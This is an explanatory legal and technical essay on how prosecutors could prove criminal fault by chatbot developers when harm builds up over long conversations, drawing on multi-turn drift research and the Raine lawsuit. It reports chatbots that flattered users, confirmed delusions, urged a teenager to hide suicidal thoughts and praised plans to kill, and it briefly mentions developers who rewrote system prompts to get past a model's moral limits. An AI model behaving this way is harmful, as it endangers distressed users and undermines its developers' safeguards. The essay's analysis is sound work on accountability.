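# Proving criminal fault by AI developers when harm emerges over long chatbot conversations

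## Criminal fault and how chatbots are made

Criminal law in the United States and the United Kingdom generally punishes a company for causing harm only if the company was also at fault, and fault is unusually hard to locate when a chatbot is involved. Suppose a company trains a model, the software that generates a chatbot's replies, and tests it before release. When testers type that they want to die, the model replies with sympathy and the number of a crisis line, so it passes. A lonely man then starts writing to the chatbot every night. After five months and several thousand messages, its replies praise his plan to kill himself, though it would have given him the crisis line number if he had described the same plan on the first evening. He carries out the plan, but no one at the company wrote or approved the replies that praised it.

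Engineers call such behaviour emergent because no one specified it and it arises from the training and the course of the conversation. Drift is the gradual movement of a model's replies away from the intended behaviour as a conversation lengthens. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes three cases of deaths after chatbot conversations, which 21 American prosecutors raised in a December 2026 letter to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. A 14-year-old in Florida shot himself in 2024 after discussing suicide with a Character.AI chatbot. A 23-year-old in Texas killed himself in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. An 18-year-old in British Columbia killed eight people in February 2026 and, according to the authorities, had used ChatGPT to plan the attack for months.

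### The act, the fault and the burden of proof

To convict the developer, meaning the company that trains the model and usually also runs the chatbot, a prosecutor normally has to prove both a forbidden act and a fault element. The forbidden act (*actus reus*) is the conduct the offence prohibits, including any result the offence requires, such as a death. The fault element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind, or the failure to meet a standard, that the offence requires. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, says that most ordinary American offences require the defendant to have acted knowingly, and that offences with no fault element are rare.

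In their letters, the prosecutors complain mainly about companies' failures to act, such as not ending dangerous conversations or not alerting the police. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962, a failure to act is a crime only if the offence expressly covers it or some other law imposes a duty to act. Where neither condition is met, a prosecutor would therefore build the case on the company's acts of releasing the model and keeping the service running.

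The prosecutor must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, which English judges usually explain by telling juries that they must be sure. Since nobody can observe a state of mind, prosecutors nearly always prove it with circumstantial evidence of what people wrote, read, ordered and ignored.

### From purpose to strict liability

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code ranks fault in four grades, from purpose down to negligence. The Code is not law. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code's drafters wanted legislatures to replace vague old words such as "maliciously" with four defined terms. Some legislatures did so almost word for word, including New Jersey's, as Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) shows. Strict liability, which requires no fault, ranks below the four grades. The table applies each grade to a car maker whose brakes fail and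 kill a driver.

| Grade | What the prosecutor must prove about the death | The car maker |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it was the defendant's "conscious object" | The maker fits a bad brake because it wants the driver dead |
| Knowledge | The defendant was aware that it was "practically certain" to follow | The maker only wants to save money, but its engineers have shown that the brake will fail on every car and kill |
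| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Tests show that one brake in 2,000 fails; managers read the result and ship the cars |
| Negligence | The defendant should have been aware of such a risk | The maker never tests the brake in the cold, as any competent maker would, and it fails in the first winter |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the defendant's state of mind | A statute forbids selling cars with defective brakes; the maker tested carefully, but one bad batch got through |

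The line between recklessness and negligence will matter most for chatbots. Both definitions require a substantial and unjustifiable risk and a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, but a reckless maker saw the risk and went ahead, while a negligent one failed to see it. A single test report, and proof that a manager read it, can move a company from negligence to recklessness. Because the risk must be unjustifiable, selling cars is lawful even though every car maker knows that some of its cars will kill someone. The benefit is large and the remaining risk is hard to remove. A chatbot developer would make the same argument about a product that many people find helpful, and the prosecutor would answer by pointing to a cheap safeguard that the developer left out.

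Three further rules in the Code help a prosecutor. Proof of a higher grade also satisfies a lower one, so a company charged with recklessness can be convicted on proof that it knew. Where an offence specifies no grade, recklessness is enough. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not. This rule covers much of what lawyers call wilful blindness, which is deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is probably true.

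When someone is killed, the offence depends largely on the grade of fault. The homicide provisions reproduced by Open Casebook divide criminal homicide into murder, manslaughter and negligent homicide. Killing purposely or knowingly is generally murder. Reckless killing is manslaughter, or murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life. Negligent killing is negligent homicide, the least serious of the three.

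English law uses "intention" where the Code uses "purpose", but a jury may also find intention where the defendant foresaw death as virtually certain, which the Code would call knowledge. English recklessness means unreasonably taking a risk one is aware of, with no separate test of gross deviation. Negligence under the Code must be gross, whereas England also recognizes ordinary negligence but leaves it mostly to the civil courts. A negligent killing in England is manslaughter only if the negligence is gross, meaning bad enough to be criminal.

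Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. According to Just Security, they argued that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. Decades later, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme, faced the charge instead. Just Security concludes that the bar for charging makers is high and that a chatbot developer's risk is currently "likely low". That forecast seems right, but neither the verdict nor the prosecutor's decision binds later courts, and neither case involved a product whose behaviour changed over months of use by one customer.

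### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Training sets these weights in two stages. In the first stage, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including cruel or dangerous text. In the second stage, the developer trains the model on examples of good conversations and on ratings of its replies, which makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The developer can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages.

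The developer chooses examples and ratings, and the training procedure finds weights that fit them. Nobody writes a rule for each thing a user might type. Sometimes the weights also produce behavior that nobody had in mind. For instance, if raters prefer warm and agreeable replies, training can also make the chatbot more likely to flatter users or agree with a bad plan.

A chatbot can reply differently to the same message. The model calculates a probability for every candidate for the next word, or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early on can change the rest of the reply. Repeating a conversation may therefore fail to reproduce the harmful reply, and a test that finds no problem is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a certain kind of message produces a dangerous reply once in 1,000 times on average.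 A tester who tries it 200 times has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous reply. If users send it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is about 63 per cent.

In a long conversation, each reply depends on the ones before it, but that arithmetic treats them as independent. A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it generates a reply. It holds the system prompt, the new message and as much of the earlier conversation as fits, including the model's own replies. The largest windows hold as much text as several novels. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software drops or summarises the oldest part. Many chatbots also have stored memory, which means that the software saves notes about the user or searches old conversations, and inserts the notes or search results into the context window of later conversations.

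A model's weights normally stay the same while a person chats, but its input changes. On the lonely man's first evening, the context window held the developer's instructions and one message from him. Five months later, it held those instructions, a long and intimate exchange full of affectionate agreement, and perhaps saved notes about his despair. The most likely continuation of the second text may be very different from that of the first, and one slightly too agreeable reply becomes part of the input for the next. Tests that use only single messages therefore reveal little about how a chatbot will behave in a long conversation.

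### The decisions that people make

The developer did not choose the fatal reply. It did choose nearly everything that made the reply more or less likely, and a claim of fault has to attach to one or more of those choices:

- which text to train on, and which kinds of reply to reward;
- what to put in the system prompt, and which safeguards to build around the model;
- whether to add stored memory, and whether to limit the length of conversations;
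- which harms to test for, how many times, and over how many turns (testers who deliberately look for harmful behaviour call this red-teaming);
- when to release the model, to whom, and with which known failures;
- how to monitor conversations, and when to end one, bring in a human reviewer or call the police;
- what to do about complaints and incidents, up to withdrawing the product.

The British Columbia case shows how much choices about monitoring can matter. OpenAI closed the future killer's account months before the shooting, but after a human review found no "credible and imminent planning", it did not alert the police. The company discovered her second account only after the shooting. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI has since said the banned account would have warranted a referral under its new protocols. People at the company set the old threshold and applied it, and a jury can judge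 those decisions whatever it thinks of the model.

Sometimes two companies share these decisions. A business that builds another company's model into its own service may write the system prompt and monitor the conversations, while the original developer controls only the training. A prosecutor then has to work out which company made the relevant decision.

### Why the developer is the suspect

A model cannot be the defendant because, as Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, it has no legal personhood, no capacity to act in the legal sense and no guilty mind, and the law currently treats it as software or property. The *Model Penal Code*, however, includes corporations, where relevant, among the "persons" who can commit offences, and a company's executives and engineers can also be charged.

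In the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, the defendant talked at length with a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika, and told it that he meant to kill the Queen. Sarai replied with approval and assured him that he could do it. Police found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him, and the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook argues that a human who had written those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English courts treat even slight encouragement as enough. The judge did not focus on whether Replika was liable.

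Krook uses the term "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004, for harms like this. The developer could not predict what the machine would do, so on this view it is hard to blame the developer, and there may be nobody else to blame. The argument is strong against a charge that requires purpose or knowledge. It is much weaker against recklessness or negligence, because both concern risk, and a company can be aware of a risk without being able to predict which chatbot response will cause the harm. Companies have had little success with the cruder argument that a chatbot is a separate entity. When Air Canada argued this about its website chatbot before a Canadian civil tribunal, the tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer, a case that Just Security also discusses.

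### Charges and lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor in the United States or the United Kingdom is publicly known to have charged a developer over a death that followed a chatbot conversation. Florida has come closest. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the state was conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a university shooting.

Courts in China have convicted chatbot developers, though for obscenity. On 3 December 2026 an appeal court in Shanghai upheld sentences of four years and 18 months for two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, but slightly changed the name of the offence. In a sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, police examiners had classed 3,618 as obscene. The trial court found that the developers had written and revised system prompts to get past the underlying model's moral limits, according to the newspaper 扬子晚报 in *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案二审宣判*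 (2026). In the city of Yuyao, six developers of a similar service received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. They pointed out that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output, as 法治日报 reports in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

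A prosecutor outside China might borrow that reasoning about control, though it would not bind the court. The convictions help very little with proving fault, because both groups of developers wanted the output for which the courts punished them, which is the highest level of fault. The developer in the example did not want such output. For a case like the example, the legal experts in Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* consider recklessness and negligence the most plausible charges. One of them, the law professor Matthew Tokson, thinks a conviction would be difficult in practice without internal documents in which the developer recognised the risk.

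Most of the litigation is civil, which means it decides whether the company must pay for a loss. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that her claims included wrongful death, product liability and unfair business practices. Character.AI and Google settled five families' suits in January 2026, according to A&E Crime + Investigation. Depending on the claim, a family may need to prove only that the product was defective or the company careless, and only that this is more likely than not. A jury that thought it 70 per cent likely that managers had seen the danger could find for the family, but in a criminal trial on the same evidence it would have to acquit the company of recklessness.

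The evidence in civil and criminal cases still overlaps. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, observe that product liability depends on what was "foreseeable" and what the company "knew", so the internal records that families' lawyers obtain may later interest a prosecutor. A settlement usually ends the lawyers' search for records before trial and leaves no verdict on what anyone at the company knew.

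## Reconstructing how the harmful conversation developed

A prosecutor cannot identify which of the developer's decisions was at fault until someone has worked out what the chatbot did and why. The same harmful reply can have different causes. If stored memory carried a user's despair into every new conversation, the relevant decision is the one to add memory. If the system prompt included an instruction never to end a conversation, the relevant decision is the one to include that instruction. If the reply was a rare accident that could equally have come on the first evening, the length of the conversation has little to do with the case.

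### Why replies change as a conversation grows

A mistake on turn 5 (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply) is usually still in the context window on turn 50. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem, but revealed the requirements one turn at a time. The models guessed at missing details, settled on an answer too early and relied on it too heavily as new information arrived.

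Meanwhile, the developer's instructions become a smaller share of the input. A 500-word system prompt makes up nearly all of it at the start of the conversation and about 1 per cent after 50,000 words. Models do not weigh every word equally, so their behaviour need not change in proportion. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Li and colleagues, who attributed the system prompt's declining influence to "attention decay", meaning that the calculation of each new word draws less on the prompt as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li's team had the model Llama 2 talk to a copy of itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. That result does not indicate when a current product would start to drift, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and two chatbots talking to each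 other are a poor substitute for a person talking to a chatbot.

Training on human ratings tends to reward agreement, so each time a user pushes back, the chatbot may give in, and its later replies then build on that concession. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical advice chatbots on WhatsApp in conversations of up to ten turns with simulated patients. In one typical exchange, the chatbot correctly told the patient to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice after the patient played the symptom down without adding any medical fact. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found a similar weakening when users kept suggesting alternative diagnoses.

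Stored memory can carry the same pattern into a new conversation. *PersistBench* (2026) tested models with neutral, open-ended questions and stored notes that recorded the user's extreme or plainly false beliefs. The models often echoed those beliefs without being pressed to.

Role-play and distress can also move a model away from its usual character. Training makes a chatbot act as a helpful assistant by default, but the underlying model can write as many other characters. Lu and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and recorded the models' internal numbers. One direction in those numbers, which they named the Assistant Axis, separated the usual assistant from the other characters. They then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the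 assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In a separate case study, Llama 3.3 70B at first answered a distressed simulated user cautiously, but ended up endorsing the user's wish to leave the world behind.

Lu and colleagues found that the model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its position a turn earlier. In one test, a run of practical questions brought a model back towards its usual character. A defence lawyer could argue from this that the model was responding to what the user had just typed, rather than sliding irreversibly for months. A prosecutor would reply that the earlier conversation had shaped the user's latest message, a qualification that Lu and colleagues also make.

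### What researchers have measured

Laban and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with more than 200,000 simulated conversations across 15 models. The average score fell from 90 per cent when a model received the whole task at once to 65 per cent when it received the task in pieces. The models' best attempts became only slightly worse. Most of the loss came from a wider gap between the best and worst attempts at the same task, so long conversations made the models less predictable. The tasks had right answers and involved no vulnerable user, so the result is only weak evidence about danger.

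Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to models misunderstanding what the user wants rather than lacking ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to recover 92 to 100 per cent of their single-turn performance. Such a remedy could interest a prosecutor trying to show that a developer left out an available safeguard, but a method published in May 2026 cannot show what was available in 2025.

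Two studies more closely resemble the cases in which people died. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns, and an AI model rated every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). The ratings got worse as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated mania and psychosis. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, though xAI's Grok was an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02.

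The rise over time should be discounted somewhat, because the simulated users were told to look for failures, which most real users don't do. A conversation also stopped once the simulated user judged that it had obtained a failure, so the last turn of a failed conversation was nearly always bad. This stopping rule alone would produce some of the rise.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) suits a legal question better because its design isolates one factor, the user's delusion. The researchers ran 4,200 conversations of 16 turns between simulated users and six models. The users' distress rose on a set schedule, and each user with a delusion was paired with one who was equally distressed but had no delusion. In the basic version of the test, fewer than 5 per cent of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion, compared with 41 per cent for Llama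 3.3 70B and 53 to 61 per cent for three smaller open models. For users without delusions, the figure stayed below 6 per cent for every model.

The models detected distress about equally often in both groups, but some were far less likely to direct a deluded user to help. Failures were associated with how far a model had already accepted the user's premises, not with how warmly it had responded to the user's feelings. A court should note the differences between models, because an expert cannot apply one model's failure rate to another. Two models rarely failed, which shows that developers can now avoid this failure, though perhaps they could not have at the time of an earlier death.

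Evidence from real conversations is scarcer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two conflicting rates of encouragement, 17 per cent and 33.3 per cent. Because all the participants had reported harm, a jury could not use any of these figures to estimate how often ordinary users receive such replies.

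The median conversation in these logs had 14 messages. Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot across hundreds of separate chats. An investigator who looks only for one very long conversation may miss a harmful pattern that spans many short ones.

Some systems hold up better in longer conversations. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested safety software built for mental health conversations and found no significant decline between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. But even 18 turns is short. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) settled on 20 turns because most of its pilot conversations had converged by about turn 15. None of these experiments ran a controlled conversation for five months. The defence will object that an expert witness who extends the results to thousands of messages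 is making a guess, even if it is a plausible one.

### How a small risk adds up

If the chance of a harmful reply is *p* on every turn, the chance of at least one in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.1 per cent per turn, the chance over 300 turns is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 per cent. A failure rate that looks negligible in a test report can therefore be a serious risk to a heavy user.

Because of drift, assuming that turns are independent and equally risky can overstate or understate the risk of a long conversation. Suppose the risk of failure in a 300-turn conversation is 0.02 per cent on each of the first 100 turns, 0.1 per cent on each of the next 100 and 1 per cent on each of the last 100. A tester who measured only opening messages would predict a 6 per cent chance of failure over the whole conversation, when the true figure is about 68 per cent.

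Now suppose that 99 conversations in 100 never produce a harmful reply, while the remaining one drifts and produces one on a tenth of its turns. The average risk is again 0.1 per cent per turn. About 1 per cent of users see a harmful reply, instead of 26 per cent, but each of them sees about 30. Because the average is the same for this product as for one whose failures fall evenly on all users, an investigator should ask the developer for failure rates by turn number and by user.

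### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April. The suit is civil, but it raises most of the problems a criminal investigator would face. The family's account appears in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, and everything in the next paragraph is an allegation.

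Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. ChatGPT urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. The model, GPT-4o, accumulated intimate details about him in its persistent memory. In May 2024 OpenAI had replaced a rule against discussing self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content, and Adam's use then rose sharply.

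The family's lawyers call the death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices" rather than describing this as emergent behaviour. Their theory is better for proving fault if the evidence supports it, but the figures alone cannot establish it. If "a few dozen" means about 30, the number of chats also rose roughly tenfold, so self-harm may have taken up much the same share of Adam's messages in April as in January. The order of events does not prove that the February change caused the surge either. Adam's worsening state, the new instructions, the memory and drift within conversations are possible causes, and any or all of these may have contributed.

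Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, on the day the family sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed Adam's misuse of the product. It added that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. Both sides may be quoting accurately, since thousands of messages can contain 100 referrals to help as well as some terrible replies. Anyone reconstructing the conversation would have to check whether the referrals became rarer as the months passed.

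No jury has decided any of this. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. On 4 August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

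### Preserving the record

A family with the user's phone or password can often read the chats, but the developer holds nearly everything else. Even a government may fail to get the chats. In the case described earlier, OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the killer's messages, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026).

A prosecutor has stronger tools. American investigators can send a preservation request under the Stored Communications Act. A covered service provider must then keep existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the request is renewed, while the investigators apply for a warrant. Courts have not settled how the Act applies to chatbot companies, so a prosecutor should seek a court order promptly. British police can apply for an overseas production order to obtain user data from an American provider.

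The request should name each kind of record, because a transcript alone leaves out most of what shaped the replies.

| What to preserve | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full log from every account, with times, uploaded files, and deleted or regenerated replies | What each side wrote, in what order, and what either party has left out |
| The exact model version and settings behind each reply | Whether behaviour changed because the company updated the model |
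| The system prompt in force on each date | What the company told the model to do about self-harm, violence or ending a chat |
| Stored memory, including old notes and what the software inserted each time | Whether a theme came from the user that day or from months earlier |
| Safety flags, and what software or staff did about them | When the company's own systems detected a risk |

Investigators need to request records from every account the user held, including the model version used in each conversation. A banned user may open another account, as the killer in British Columbia did. Logs that users export often omit the model version, and Moore and colleagues could not tell which model nine of their 19 participants had used.

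Software can then sort thousands of messages in the log, but people must check its work. In a study by Moore and colleagues, an AI model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but human reviewers confirmed only 82. Reviewing flagged messages won't find those the software missed, so investigators should also read a random sample of the rest.

The categories in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* would suit this work. Reviewers grade the risk in each user message on five levels, from none to an actual attempt, and then mark whether the chatbot recognised the risk, partly recognised it or missed it. This produces a timeline of danger and response, but it will not settle exactly when the danger became obvious. In the *Risk Governance* study, when two or more annotators agreed that a conversation contained risk, they placed its onset at the same turn in only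 61.3 per cent of those conversations. A prosecutor would therefore do better to show the jury a range of messages over which the danger became obvious than to rely on a single one.

### Replaying the conversation

The log shows what the chatbot wrote but not why. To find out why, experts have to rerun the conversation, and because replies vary at random, they can conclude almost nothing from a single run. A sound procedure has four steps.

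1. Restore the service as it was on the day, with the same model version, system prompt, memory notes, safety software and settings.
2. Feed in the real conversation up to the message before the harmful reply, and generate that reply several hundred times. The share of harmful replies is an estimate of how likely one was at that point.
3. Change one factor and repeat. Remove the memory notes, restore an older system prompt, cut the history to the last ten turns, or swap an early agreeable reply for a neutral one.
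4. Have people rate the replies without knowing which version produced them.

Suppose 40 of 200 replays produce a harmful reply with everything in place. That falls to 38 without the memory notes, and to 6 with only the user's final message and no history. Chance would almost never produce a gap as large as that between 40 and 6, so the history mattered. The memory notes apparently did not matter much, at least while the full history was there. Experts should also test likely pairs of factors, because an instruction never to leave a conversation, for example, might do harm only when the memory notes repeatedly mention the user's despair.

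Researchers already use designs of this kind. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested a model on the same question with no history, with the full chat history, and with notes from each of three commercial memory systems, which separates the effect of the history from that of the notes. Lu and colleagues replayed conversations with identical user messages while keeping the model's internal numbers within the usual range for the assistant character. In their examples, the model then gave safer replies in place of the harmful ones, which is good evidence that the shift in character had helped cause the harmful replies.

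Investigators who rerun a conversation need to choose the model's settings carefully. Aquilina and colleagues made their models always pick the most probable next word, which makes an experiment easier to repeat, but an investigator who did the same would see only one of the many replies the user might have received. Broad patterns can still hold when individual replies vary. When Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each pairing of user and chatbot three times, the safety scores were fairly consistent from run to run.

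Regenerating one reply shows how likely it was once the conversation had reached that point. It is harder to test how likely the conversation was to get there. Experts can start from the first message and feed in the user's original messages in order, but the user wrote those messages in response to the original replies. Lu and colleagues found that this did not dramatically disrupt their conversations, which were short. In a conversation lasting five months, a new reply in the first week could easily make everything the user later typed irrelevant. Experts could use a simulated user instead, but they would be guessing what the real user would have typed. Replaying a conversation also cannot establish whether the original caused the death.

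The developer's cooperation, or a court order, is close to essential for this reconstruction. Outsiders can send messages to many commercial models through a programming interface, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that this interface lacks the consumer product's memory features. A family's expert who uses it is therefore testing the model without part of the service that the user had.

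### When the model has been retired

Companies replace models much faster than courts decide cases. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten months after Adam Raine's death. Withdrawing a model does not delete its weights, and while the company still has them, a court can order it to preserve them and let experts run the model. The order should also cover the memory software and safety filters around the model, because they also shaped the chatbot's replies.

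If the retired model's weights are gone, investigators can still read in the log what the chatbot wrote and which warnings the safety software raised, but they cannot measure how probable the harmful reply was or test whether a different system prompt would have prevented it. Running the conversation through the successor model measures only the successor, and would probably make the retired model look safer than it was, since Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models mostly behave better than older ones from the same company. The developer's tests of the old version before and after release may be the only measurements left.

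## Reading test and monitoring records as evidence of foreseeability

A developer's test and monitoring records are the best evidence of what it could have foreseen. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated that kind of harm at the time. A prosecutor must prove foreseeability to establish negligence, and must also prove that the developer was actually aware of the risk to establish recklessness. Prosecutors will usually look for proof of that awareness in the same records.

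Lawyers will argue about how specific a warning has to be. In the example of the lonely man, people at the company could have known about the danger in four ways:

- **In general:** chatbots sometimes encourage suicide.
- **For this kind of user:** isolated people who write every night are at particular risk.
- **For this model:** its safeguards weaken in long conversations.
- **For this person:** he had described a plan to kill himself.

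A company's general knowledge of a risk proves little by itself. The more closely that knowledge relates to the man who died, the harder it is for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen his death.

### What each record can prove

| Record | What a prosecutor may be able to prove with it | What the defence will answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | This model can produce the harmful reply | Testers provoked it in ways that real users rarely do |
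| Long-conversation evaluation | This model fails more often as a conversation lengthens, perhaps with one kind of user | Simulated users are a poor guide to real ones |
| Launch review, the internal decision to release | Named people knew of a risk in this model and released it | They weighed the risk and had good reasons |
| System card, the public report on a model's tests and known risks | The company knew of a weakness by the date of publication | It disclosed the weakness openly |
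| Incident report | The product had already harmed, or nearly harmed, a similar user | The earlier case had a different cause |
| Live safety flag, an automatic warning about a conversation | The company's software had marked this person as at risk | Nobody read the flag, and many flags are false alarms |
| User complaint | Someone had told the company about the behaviour, or even about this person | It was one of thousands |

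The launch review is often the most valuable of these because it links a risk to a decision and the people who made it. A red-team report, by contrast, may never have reached the person who approved the release. System cards are the easiest records to get, but they leave gaps. OpenAI publishes them for big launches, but it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so an investigator who reads only the original card may learn nothing about the version the victim used.

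Business records can matter too. A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Such a paper might help explain why someone accepted a danger, but it does not prove that anyone knew of one.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

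OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives an unusually frank account of what staff knew before the company released an update to GPT-4o. The automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but no test in the release process measured it. Company researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

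OpenAI thought that several changes had together caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI model designer wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Employees' posts are also evidence, and this designer stressed a different cause than the company did. An investigator would want the internal messages behind both accounts.

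A prosecutor could use this account to prove that OpenAI knew of the general risk, had a warning about this version and decided to go ahead. It falls well short of proving that anyone foresaw a death, because a tester who says a chatbot's manner is slightly off is not warning that a user may die. After the release, OpenAI connected sycophancy with mental health and risky behaviour. Recklessness depends on whether anyone there had made that connection before 24 April.

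The dates also limit the cases in which the account is useful as evidence. Adam Raine died on 11 April, so the update cannot have contributed to his death, although the earlier discussions of sycophancy may have concerned the version he used. If a death occurred after 2 May, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that an overly agreeable chatbot can endanger users in distress.

### The August 2025 statement on long conversations

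OpenAI made its most important public admission about drift in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post it published on the day the Raines sued. The company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, which is very close to that of the lonely man, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but "after many messages over a long period of time" it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that its blocking software had let some content through, usually because the software rated the content as less severe than it was.

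OpenAI's post of 26 August 2025 is strong evidence, for any later death, that the company knew of the risk in its own product. It proves less about Adam Raine's death four months earlier, because OpenAI wrote only that it had learned of the problem "over time". To establish when, a prosecutor would look for the dated test result, incident report or email from which staff learned of it. The post also gives no failure rate, so it does not show that the risk was substantial, as recklessness requires.

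According to the post, OpenAI at that time sent conversations to a small team of human reviewers if the user seemed to be planning to harm others. The reviewers could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. For privacy reasons, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police. An investigator may therefore find a reviewer's written decision about the killer after a killing, but only automatic flags after a suicide.

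### The October 2025 estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Minors' Access to AI 'Companions'* (2025) converts this into about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

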